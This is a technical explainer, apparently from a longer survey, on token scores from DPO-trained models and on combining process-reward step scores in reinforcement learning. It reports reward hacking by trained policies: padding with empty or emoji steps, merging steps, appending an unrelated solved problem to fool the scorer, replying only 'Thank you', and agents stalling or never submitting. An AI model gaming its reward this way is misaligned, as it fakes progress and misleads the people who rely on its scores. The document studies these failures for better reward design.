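No useful scorer could reach 100% agreement on all possible pairs, the ideal that the researchers use to judge the 57% and 60% rates. After training with SP-PRM, agreement was still only a little above 55% at 5 tokens and about 65% at 50. The gap between any of these rates and 100% therefore doesn't measure how much repair remains. A decoder can find the best response under a condition weaker than the consistency rule. If each prefix had the score of its best possible ending, a would score 3 and c would score 2. The decoder would correctly choose a, although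 these scores break the rule because cd beats ae.

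## Do token scores read out of a preference-trained language model show which tokens were good?

Training a language model on preferences yields a score for every token. The sum of these scores ranks whole responses fairly well, but there is little evidence that a single score shows whether its token was good. Training usually constrains only the sum, as in an additive model.

### From one preference to a score for every token

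The scores come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward r while staying close to a reference model. For a given prompt, the policy that best meets this goal is

π*(response) = π_ref(response) · e^(r/β) / Z,

where β sets the cost of drifting from the reference and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

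r = β log(π*(response) / π_ref(response)) + β log Z.

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward and trains the language model π directly:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

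token score = β log(π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)).

Adding these terms over a reasoning step, or over one turn of an agent's conversation, gives a score for that unit. PPO subtracts a similar ratio to penalize drift from the reference model, but in DPO that drift serves as the reward signal because the preferences caused it.

Suppose the response is "It is Paris." and β is 1. The table compares two models that DPO might produce.

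| Token | Reference probability | Model A | Score | Model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.051 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.69 |

Both models make the response twice as likely as the reference model does, so the response contributes the same amount to the loss in both cases. However, the token scores assign the credit to "Paris" in model A and to "It" in model B.

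### What the scores would mean after perfect training

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, make the theoretical case for treating these scores as credit. They show that at the optimum

token score = r(token) + V*(prefix after the token) − V*(prefix before it),

where V* is the optimal value function, with the cost of drifting included. The score is therefore the token's advantage under the optimal policy, and differs from the true token reward only by potential shaping. Their theorem covers any reward on tokens, provided that the compared responses start from the same prompt and run to the end.

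This is consistent with the example of models A and B, because reaching the optimum requires much more than fitting one response. A probability distribution over all complete responses determines the probability of every next token, so if comparisons determined the relative reward of every possible response, only one set of token scores would fit.

Real data contain only a few responses per prompt, which can leave it unclear which tokens deserve credit. Suppose a response has an opening, X or Y, and an ending, C or D, and the reference model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Labellers compare only XC with YC and prefer XC six times out of seven. One model fits these labels by raising the probability of X to 0.857 and leaving the ending probabilities unchanged. Another leaves the opening probabilities unchanged but gives C a probability of 0.9 after X and 0.15 after Y. Both match the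 labels exactly, but the first puts all the credit on the opening and the second puts it all on the ending. Choosing between them would require comparisons with XD and YD. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantage is to the true one.

Even the ideal scores may not measure what a reader expects. When the reward arrives only at the end, the optimal value of a prefix is

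V* = β log(average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's continuations).

Suppose a correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and β = 0.1. The value is 1 if every continuation is correct, 0.93 if half are, and 0 if none are. A token that cuts the success rate from 100% to 50% therefore scores only −0.07, while one that cuts it from 50% to zero scores −0.93, even though both lower the reference model's success rate by the same amount. The scores differ because the formula assumes that the optimal policy takes over after the token and mostly produces the good continuations.

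A score of zero doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones either. If the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, their scores with β = 1 are 0.47 and −0.92. The average score over tokens sampled from the reference model is −0.22. Rafailov and colleagues show that this average is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference model. They use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely when the reference model has already been trained on them.

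### A misstated salary

Rafailov and colleagues also looked for credit assignment in a trained model. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of Reddit post summaries. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of 38k to 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer was 250k and the job was a management position. Both errors stood out in the token scores, while the other tokens' scores hardly changed.

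*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this work as demonstrating token-level credit assignment. Rafailov and colleagues are more cautious, calling their evidence qualitative and asking for a larger study. Their example also doesn't control for surprise. The altered words were both wrong and unexpected, so a scorer that reacts to unexpected wording might have picked them out too. Replacing a correct word with an equally correct but unusual one would help show whether the scores respond to errors or to surprise.

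The search experiment tests the scores less directly. In theory, searching for the most probable text under an optimal DPO policy is equivalent to searching for the highest-reward text with the right value function. Searching with the scores and keeping five partial summaries instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

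### Training on every prefix

For mathematics, developers can replace preferences with automatic checks of the final answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trains an implicit process reward model this way, and the PRIME method keeps updating such a model on the policy's latest responses during reinforcement learning. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss, which treats σ(sum of token scores) as the probability that a response is correct. During use, the sum of the token scores up to a step serves as the value of that prefix.

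These labels determine each response's total score as well as the differences between responses, but they don't determine how the total is divided among tokens. Using a log-ratio as the score also restricts the totals. The ratio π/π_ref must average 1 over the reference model's responses, so the totals for one prompt can't all be positive. Since a positive total means a predicted probability of success above one half, the model can't predict this for every response to an easy prompt, even if all of them are correct.

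Gao and colleagues trace the unreliability of token scores to the difference between the trained sum and the queried parts. Their alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains on every prefix. For the first t tokens, it computes

v_t = (sum of the first t token scores) / t.

The loss for a response is the average over all its prefixes of

- −log σ(v_t − m) if the final answer is correct
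- −log(1 − σ(v_t + m)) if it is wrong.

Like PARGS, the method gives each prefix the label of its complete response. With representative samples and no margin, averaging over continuations would give the prefix's chance of success, which temporally coherent reward models also aim to estimate. The margin m, set to 5 in the main experiments, pushes the scores of good and bad prefixes further apart, so the score separates the two groups but isn't a calibrated probability.

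In the Paris example, this loss can distinguish models A and B. Suppose the data also contain the wrong answer "It is Lyon." The prefix "It" then has one correct and one wrong label, so its best score is 0, as in model A. Model B's score of 0.69 would raise the loss. Under the old loss, lower scores later in the response could offset it.

### Does prefix training find the wrong step?

Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on responses from a fine-tuned policy whose reasoning carries tags such as "assess" and "verify". In the first test, the models chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from the same policy, in the same format. In the second, ProcessBench, the models had to find the first wrong step in solutions with a different format. The table gives accuracy for the first test and F1 for the second, both out of 100. Q-RM is an explicit token-level reward model trained on pairs of responses.

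| Reward model | Qwen3-0.6B, choosing solutions | Qwen3-0.6B, ProcessBench | Qwen3-8B, choosing solutions | Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Implicit process reward model | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| IPVRM | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |
| Q-RM | 27.1 | 38.2 | 47.3 | 45.3 |

The two older implicit models were nearly as good as IPVRM at choosing solutions but much worse at finding errors, especially with the smaller language model. Gao and colleagues infer that training on whole responses makes the scores depend on the format of the training data. But the error-finding test changes both the unit and the format, so it can't separate their effects. Finding errors in tagged solutions, or choosing among whole solutions in the new format, would be a cleaner test.

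IPVRM doesn't entirely remove the mismatch either. Its loss uses the average score of a prefix, but the ProcessBench results above use the sum over one step's own tokens. Using the sum over the whole prefix instead lowers IPVRM's F1 on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 32.1.

The results are much weaker for single tokens. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens and finished the solution once from each, which gave 2,500 branches. IPVRM's prefix value predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in value caused by the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

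As the researchers point out, one token rarely decides a long solution, so even a perfect token score would correlate only weakly with the outcome. If the choice of token typically shifted the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the best possible correlation with a single outcome would be about 0.1. The token scores may still carry information, but this result gives no reason to trust them individually.

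### Adding the scores to a true outcome

The same project tested the scores in reinforcement learning, where an automatic verifier also checked each final answer. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Added to the verifier's reward | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO scores | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
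| IPVRM scores | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| IPVRM scores, with updates to unsampled tokens | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

DPO scores helped two of the four models and hurt the other two. With the ordinary implicit process reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached only 13.3, lower than with the verifier alone. PRIME reached 15.2 on that model and 34.4 on Qwen3-8B, but did worse than the verifier alone on both Llama models. IPVRM did better than the verifier alone on every model, though only slightly on the Llama models.

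Unlike most reward models, an implicit reward model scores every possible next token in one pass, so training can also update tokens that the policy didn't choose, as in the last row. Gao and colleagues include only tokens with a probability of at least 10%, which leaves an average of 1.33 candidates per position. They warn that unreliable scores could make these updates harmful, but on Qwen3-0.6B the updates helped the ordinary implicit model most, raising its result from 13.3 to 14.7.

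Part of IPVRM's advantage comes from rebalancing the data and adjusting each prediction for the prompt's difficulty, which are separate from the prefix loss. These changes address the growing excess of correct answers over wrong ones on easy prompts as the policy improves. With unsampled tokens included, switching from the ordinary implicit model to IPVRM raised accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B from 14.7 to 15.4, and rebalancing raised it to 16.7. The prefix loss therefore accounts for 0.7 points of the 2.0-point gain.

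### Scores that follow the wording

The scores also depend on the wording of a response. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which are the usual kind and have an extra scoring layer. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained on the same data with the same loss.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how one training update affects other responses. An explicit model tends to raise the reward of any response whose internal state resembles that of the preferred one. An implicit model can raise a response's reward only by making particular tokens more likely, which takes probability from the alternatives. For example, if the reference model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.4 each as the first word of an answer, and training changes these to 0.8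 and 0.15, their scores with β = 1 are 0.69 and −0.98, although the words mean the same thing.

To test this, the researchers used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing responses, trained reward models to prefer the agreeing ones, then tested the models on paraphrases. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but training had reversed the implicit models' ranking, so they were right in only about 2% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

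Eight handwritten responses are an extreme case. In a broader test, Razin and colleagues trained six pairs of models on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated chatbot responses, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

| Test responses | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
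| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on both the original and the altered wording, but better on new subjects. When trained on mathematics instead, both kinds ranked responses to similar problems almost perfectly. On a different set of mathematical responses, the explicit models reached 98.8% accuracy and the implicit ones 51.5%.

These tests concern whole responses and don't show which tokens receive misplaced credit. But if rewording a response changes its total score, some token scores must change too. A low token score may therefore mean that the model gave a different phrase a higher probability.

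### Rankings that move during training

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked the size of token scores over a DPO run. The tokens with the largest scores early in training overlapped by only 56% with those late in training. In a separate run, a small network computed token weights from the size of each score and the reference model's uncertainty. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight at the start were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance.

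Token rankings are bound to shift somewhat during training. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference, so all the scores start at zero and the first rankings are mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier work found high scores on punctuation and line breaks, and that the ranking becomes more reliable as it stabilises.

Their measurements show that the token ranking stabilises during training, but not that it ranks the right tokens highest. The correlation of the weights with those of the final checkpoint rises from 0.49 to 1, but the last value has to be 1 because it compares the final checkpoint with itself. The learning rate also falls towards zero, which would slow any changes whether the scores were right or wrong. Agreement between independent runs, or with people who mark the decisive words, would be better evidence that the scores are right. Zhao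 and colleagues concede that potential shaping allows other token scores, and treat the log-ratio as a practical convention.

The convention can still improve training. Se-DPO multiplies each token's score by its current weight in the DPO loss. On Llama-3-8B, with one of two sources of preference labels, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 40.8% to 50.6%, but lowered the average rating on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, from 8.2 to 6.9. Weights frozen after a short warm-up reached a win rate of only 41.2%. Those weights came from the noisiest part of training, so the comparison supports updating the weights but doesn't show that the later ones identify good tokens.

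### Which uses survive?

Token scores are most reliable for ranking whole responses, because the ranking uses their sum, which training constrains. In one test by Razin and colleagues, implicit reward models learned to recognise a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to its start. They chose the valid route over an invalid one 99.3% of the time, although they couldn't generate any valid routes. An explicit reward model is still safer for ranking ordinary chat responses, because implicit models are sensitive to wording.

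Token scores can also help when something more reliable determines the total reward. Zhong and colleagues developed reinforced token optimisation, which adds DPO's token scores to PPO and a separate reward for the whole response at the end. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, it reached a win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. They then moved the token scores without changing their total:

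| Where the token scores arrive | Win rate |
|---|---|
| At each token | 27.0% |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8% |
| At the end of the response | 21.1% |

Earlier feedback made learning easier, but this doesn't show that the right tokens received credit, because no run divided the same total credit evenly or at random among the tokens for comparison.

In another version, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the DPO scores from the last token's reward, so that only the separate reward determined the total. The win rate was 27.5%, so the benefit didn't depend on DPO's judgement of the whole response. This version is exact potential shaping, with the running total of the token scores as the potential. Wrong token scores could therefore slow learning but couldn't change which policy is best. In their verifier experiments, Gao and colleagues added the implicit scores without subtracting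 their total, so wrong scores could change which policy is best.

Support is much weaker for using a single token's score to mark a word as an error or to choose the next token. Both uses depend on how the total score is divided among the tokens, and a token's score can change with the phrasing or the training checkpoint even when its contribution to the answer stays the same.

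## What goes wrong when scores for single steps are combined into one training reward?

A process reward model scores one step at a time, but reinforcement learning needs a reward that reflects how good the whole solution is. Developers combine the step scores with a rule, such as adding them up, and the policy learns to do whatever raises the combined score. Several of the resulting exploits would work even if every step score were correct.

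### How developers train a process reward model

Step labels come from people or from sampled continuations. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each line of a mathematical solution as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. Their training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. With sampled continuations, the label is the fraction that reach the right answer, such as 0.75 for six out of eight.

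For a solution with score s_k after step k and label y_k, the usual loss is

loss = −(sum over all steps k of [y_k log s_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − s_k)]).

Each step's score has its own label and its own term in the reward model's loss. The loss never uses the total, mean or minimum of the scores, so even fitting every label perfectly does not determine how to combine the scores into one number.

How step scores should be combined depends partly on what the labels mean. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. Because their labels stop at the first mistake, each score estimates the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, so the product estimates the chance that the whole solution is correct. When the labels are success rates of sampled continuations, the score after the last step alone estimates the chance that the answer is right. If a three-step solution scores 0.5 at every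 step, that estimate is 0.5, but the product is 0.125 because it counts the same uncertainty three times. Developers don't always follow this logic. *SCAN* (2025) trains its scorer on sampled continuations, yet its main experiments rank solutions by their lowest step score.

### Why ranking hides the problem

Whether step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum matters little when they only rank finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues, who did no reinforcement learning, picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem and got 78.2% of the answers right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they treated neutral steps as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. They noted that the product slightly disfavours long solutions.

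Two rules for combining step scores can have similar accuracy but select different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for a solution of n steps. With the same scorer and 32 solutions per problem, each rule yielded 447 correct answers on 500 grade-school problems. On 500 harder problems, they yielded 372 and 369. But the selected solutions differed on 121 of the easier problems and 216 of the harder ones.

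Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, scored it again and checked whether the rule now picked a different winner. The winner changed more often with the product for all seven scorers on both problem sets, by 9.6 percentage points on average, although for the scorer in the accuracy comparison the difference was small enough to be chance. The product is sensitive to deletion because it depends on the number of steps. Twenty steps with scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.36 and nineteen multiply to 0.38, while the geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases.

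Other comparisons differ on how much the rule for combining step scores matters. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which studies reasoning about images, found that its improved scorer helped by a similar amount under several rules. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports larger effects. Ranking by the highest step score did badly, because one good step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum.

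All these rules rank solutions from a language model that was not trained with the rule as its reward. A search over many candidates can find some that exploit the scorer, but training changes the solutions the model writes.

### What each rule pays for

A solution might have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The policy could add three easy steps, such as restating a known quantity, that score 0.95 each. It could also write the whole solution as one step, which scores 0.7 in this example because the weak part stands out less.

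| Rule | Original | Three easy steps added | Merged into one step | What the policy gains from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 5.25 | 0.70 | Any extra step with a positive score |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | Padding that scores above the average |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Merging steps |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.70 | Merging steps |

The easy steps are correct, so the scorer makes no mistake by rating them highly. The fault is in paying for them.

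Multiplying the scores rewards merging steps even if the merged step scores only 0.6, the same as its weakest part. The minimum is then the same with or without merging, but random scoring errors still favour merging. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives a low score to one correct step in ten. A flawless ten-step solution then has a 65% chance of at least one low score, compared with 10% for a single-step solution. The geometric mean has the same weakness as the ordinary mean, with values of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.70 for the three versions. Summing negative scores reverses the usual incentive and rewards the policy for writing fewer steps.

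### Paying for every step

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, adding the sum of the step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. The model ended up less accurate than with the final-answer reward alone, and its solutions grew longer and had many more steps.

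In one example, the model wrote sensible steps that scored 0.93 to 0.98, then continued with steps consisting of a single word or an emoji, some of which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146. When scores are summed, even a poor step increases the total if its score is above zero. A hundred empty steps at 0.15 each add about as much as sixteen good ones.

One of the researchers' remedies, Clip, turns the scores into penalties:

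reward for a step = min(score − η, 0).

With a threshold η of 0.8, a good step gets a reward of 0 and an empty step with a score of 0.15 gets −0.65. The total can never exceed zero, so the policy gains nothing by padding. Doing very little also avoids any penalty, so the policy still needs the final-answer reward as an incentive to finish. The other remedy, Delta, uses the difference between successive scores as the reward. Both remedies stabilised training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

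Agents that use software have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent that was rewarded for each step and learned to keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only in successful runs overcorrects, because an agent that fails every run early in training receives no reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses simple rules that only subtract reward, for example for repeated commands or turns without an action. *SeekJudge* (2026) averages the step scores so that a longer run earns nothing extra, although an average still rewards padding with easy steps.

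Counting can also go wrong when the steps are critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching those written by people. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also accounted for superfluous critiques worked for longer, but eventually the model began to repeat identical ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

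### PURE: replacing the sum with the minimum

Reinforcement learning can define the return as something other than the sum of rewards. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) lists alternatives that a program can compute backwards from the last step. To compute the minimum, the program compares each reward with the lowest later reward and keeps the smaller.

*Stop Summation* introduces PURE, a method based on this idea. It observes that people usually rank solutions by their lowest step score but train policies on the sum, and argues that training should have the same objective as ranking. This argument alone doesn't settle the choice of the minimum, because the product of the step scores ranks solutions about as well. A stronger reason to use the minimum is that it stays within the range of a single step score, however many steps the policy writes.

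If step w has the lowest score, PURE defines the return from step t as

- the lowest score from step t onwards, if t is no later than w
- 0, if t is later than w.

Suppose a solution begins with two planning steps, makes a mistake in the third and then continues. PURE's scorer gives wrong steps negative scores.

| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
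| 2, planning | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3, mistake | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4, continuation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If we ignore the baseline that training normally subtracts, summing the step scores makes the planning steps more likely even though the solution failed. Taking the minimum makes every step up to the mistake less likely, as a penalty for a wrong final answer would. This also penalizes two good steps, so PURE trades some of the detail in the step scores for stability.

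To avoid rewriting the training code, the developers transform the scores first:

new score_i = score_i · exp(−score_i / T) / (sum of exp(−score_j / T) over all steps j).

The fraction is a softmax that gives low scores most of the weight. With T = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the mistaken step in the example keeps a score of almost exactly −0.5, and the other steps' scores become nearly zero. Ordinary code can then sum the transformed scores, and the total is close to the minimum score. In a comparison on one model, T = 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 45.6%, while both 0.01 and 1 gave 42.8%, so the closer approximation to the minimum, at T = 0.01, didn't improve accuracy.

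PURE's developers trained their scorer on human labels from Lightman and colleagues and tested PURE on three language models. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only, with the minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
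| Step scores, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

When the step scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below where it started. This happened both with step scores alone and when 10% of the problems had final-answer rewards. The stable runs used the same scorer, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule for combining scores better than most evidence on this subject.

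Taking the minimum also made learning faster. On one benchmark, runs with step scores needed about 30% of the training steps to match the accuracy of the run rewarded only for final answers. The lead in final accuracy is less certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed reward beat final answers alone by 5 points, but 4.5 of those points came from a single benchmark. All the figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so a run that later fails looks better than it should.

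The runs that used only step scores failed later. *Stop Summation* describes three ways the policy exploited its training, each with a different cause.

When the step scores were summed, the policy wrote plans for a calculation but never carried it out. The scorer rated planning steps higher than steps that did the calculation, and adding up later rewards widened the gap. Using the minimum instead of the sum removed this exploit.

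The policy stopped using the double line breaks that separated its steps, so each response became a single step. In this version of the training, the developers subtracted a baseline from each step's reward, equal to the average reward per step in other responses. Suppose two responses each have a total reward of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1. A response with two steps keeps 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while one with ten steps gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The developers solved this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, which doesn't depend on the number of steps.

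In every experiment that used step scores alone, the policy began giving responses with no reasoning steps, either empty or an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you." In one run this began at training step 270, when correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward rose. The developers attribute the failure to the scorer reading from left to right, which means it has no information about whether anything follows the phrase.

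The step labels also contribute to this last problem. A polite phrase contains no mathematical mistake, and a language model that continued from it could still solve the math problem. Neither kind of step label records that the response ended there. Final-answer rewards do record this, and providing them for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training about as stable as providing them for all of them.

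### When the policy draws the boundaries

*Stop Summation*'s one-step exploit was possible because the policy wrote the line breaks. *ScalePRM* tested four reward formulas and found three exploits, all of which rely on the policy controlling where something begins or ends. *ScalePRM*'s scorer is a language model that writes a verdict on every step and then a final verdict on the solution. The policy marks its steps with tags, and training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average reward of 16 solutions to the same problem.

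| Reward | How it works | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 1 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect" | Append another problem with a correct solution, unless format rules prevented it |
| Step-augmented | 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × final verdict | Split the work into more steps |
| Selective advantage | Rewards only correct steps in good solutions and penalises only wrong steps in bad ones | Write ever more steps |
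| Global step reward | Gives each of K steps +1/K or −1/K, then combines this with the final verdict | Put everything into one step |

**Appended solutions** can also inflate the reward, though this failure doesn't involve combining step scores. In one case, the policy gave a wrong answer to a problem about walking speed, then solved an unrelated exercise on matrices, and the scorer returned a perfect verdict. With the two scorers that judged steps before giving a verdict, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers prevented this by accepting only responses with a single marked answer and nothing after it, so the policy could no longer control what the scorer treated as the solution.

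**Step inflation** occurs because the step-augmented reward averages over steps. *ScalePRM* shows a problem that the policy solved in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the same correct answer. Splitting correct steps raises the reward only if the solution also contains a wrong step, because otherwise the share of correct steps is already 100%. The longer solution does contain a mistake, listing 14 among the numbers greater than 16. One wrong step lowers the reward by 0.4/19 = 0.021 in a 19-step solution, but by only 0.4/39 = 0.010 in a 39-step solution.

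Inflation was worse with the selective advantage, for a different reason. This formula penalises only the steps marked as wrong, and the scorer found few of the errors in very long solutions, so a long failed solution could receive almost no penalty. *ScalePRM* found this exploit when there was no penalty on the number of steps. The selective advantage still had the highest accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone, and the step-augmented reward had the lowest.

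**Reduction to one step** came from the global step reward, because the method subtracts the average reward of all steps in the group from each step's reward. *ScalePRM* instead points out that a single correct step earns 1/1 while each of several steps earns only a fraction, but this doesn't explain the difference, since ten correct steps at 1/10 each also add up to 1. In a group with two fully correct solutions, one of one step and one of ten, the average over the eleven steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. After the subtraction, the short solution totals 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and the long one totals 10 × (0.1 − 0.18) = −0.82 (using the unrounded average). PURE's step baseline has the same fault, which would occur even with a perfect scorer.

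Marking step boundaries differently may not make step rewards useful. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided responses into steps by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and tried several sources of step rewards. None gave a useful learning signal for any of the three model sizes on either dataset.

### Good steps in unfinished work

A policy can also neglect the task without gaining anything from the number of steps. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers. Its tasks were selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The last task, Fine Cut, took the longest. One AI model judged every turn, and another judged the finished work on tasks where an automatic comparison with the real trailer wasn't enough.

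The advantage of a turn was

A = A_outcome + λ · A_process,

where A_process compared the turn's score with those of other attempts at the same turn number. Because this comparison subtracts the average for that turn number, a run didn't automatically earn more by lasting longer. The agent earned more by making each turn look better than its rivals.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
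|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Process weight λ fixed at 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the agent inspected more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. These habits can be useful, and the Fine Cut score was higher than with outcome training. But the agent often kept collecting evidence until its budget ran out. After update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent's score on shot selection was 0.657 before any training and 0.482 afterward.

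Judging turns separately makes this failure hard to prevent. Looking at one more image may be reasonable on turn 20 and again on turn 60, even if doing so every time leaves no budget to deliver the edit. Better judgements of each turn would help only if they also accounted for the remaining budget.

Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, then reduced it to zero over the next 10. The agent kept many of its new habits and finished far more often. Its Fine Cut score was 45% higher than with outcome training, and it ordered shots better but selected and trimmed them slightly worse. The researchers chose when to reduce λ after seeing the reward curves from the run with fixed λ, so other tasks would probably need a different schedule.

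### Errors in the scores themselves

If a reward model misjudges individual steps, changing how its scores are combined cannot correct those errors, and neither can querying it only on the unit it was trained on. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in two widely used process reward models, Qwen and Skywork, by changing either a solution or its question and recording the average change in the solution's score.

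| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models were rightly insensitive to rephrasing, but neither reliably detected when a solution belonged to a different question. The paper describes Skywork as better at this, but these averages don't support that.

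Part of the difference between the columns may come from the rule for combining step scores rather than from the scorer. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score for Qwen, which was trained to find the first error, and the last step's score for Skywork, which was trained to estimate the chance of success. One bad step is enough to lower the minimum, but the last step's score can rise again after a false assumption in an earlier step.

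The researchers then trained a small language model on competition problems, with these scores as its only reward. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. Low accuracy alone doesn't show that the scorer was at fault, because the problems were very hard for a model of this size, but a further test does show it. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered it to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore came from how the solutions were worded.

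With Qwen, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no error, so even a perfect judge of single steps could accept it. Because the reward is the minimum of the step scores, a response with only that one accepted step would get a perfect score. Checking the final answer would have revealed the failure immediately.

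## What goes wrong when search picks among partial solutions by their scores?

A search guided by a process reward model can discard correct solutions early and keep wrong ones that score well. Training updates produced the exploits in the last section, but search finds overrated text even with the language model frozen, because it tries many continuations and keeps those with the highest scores.

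### One scorer, consulted at every step

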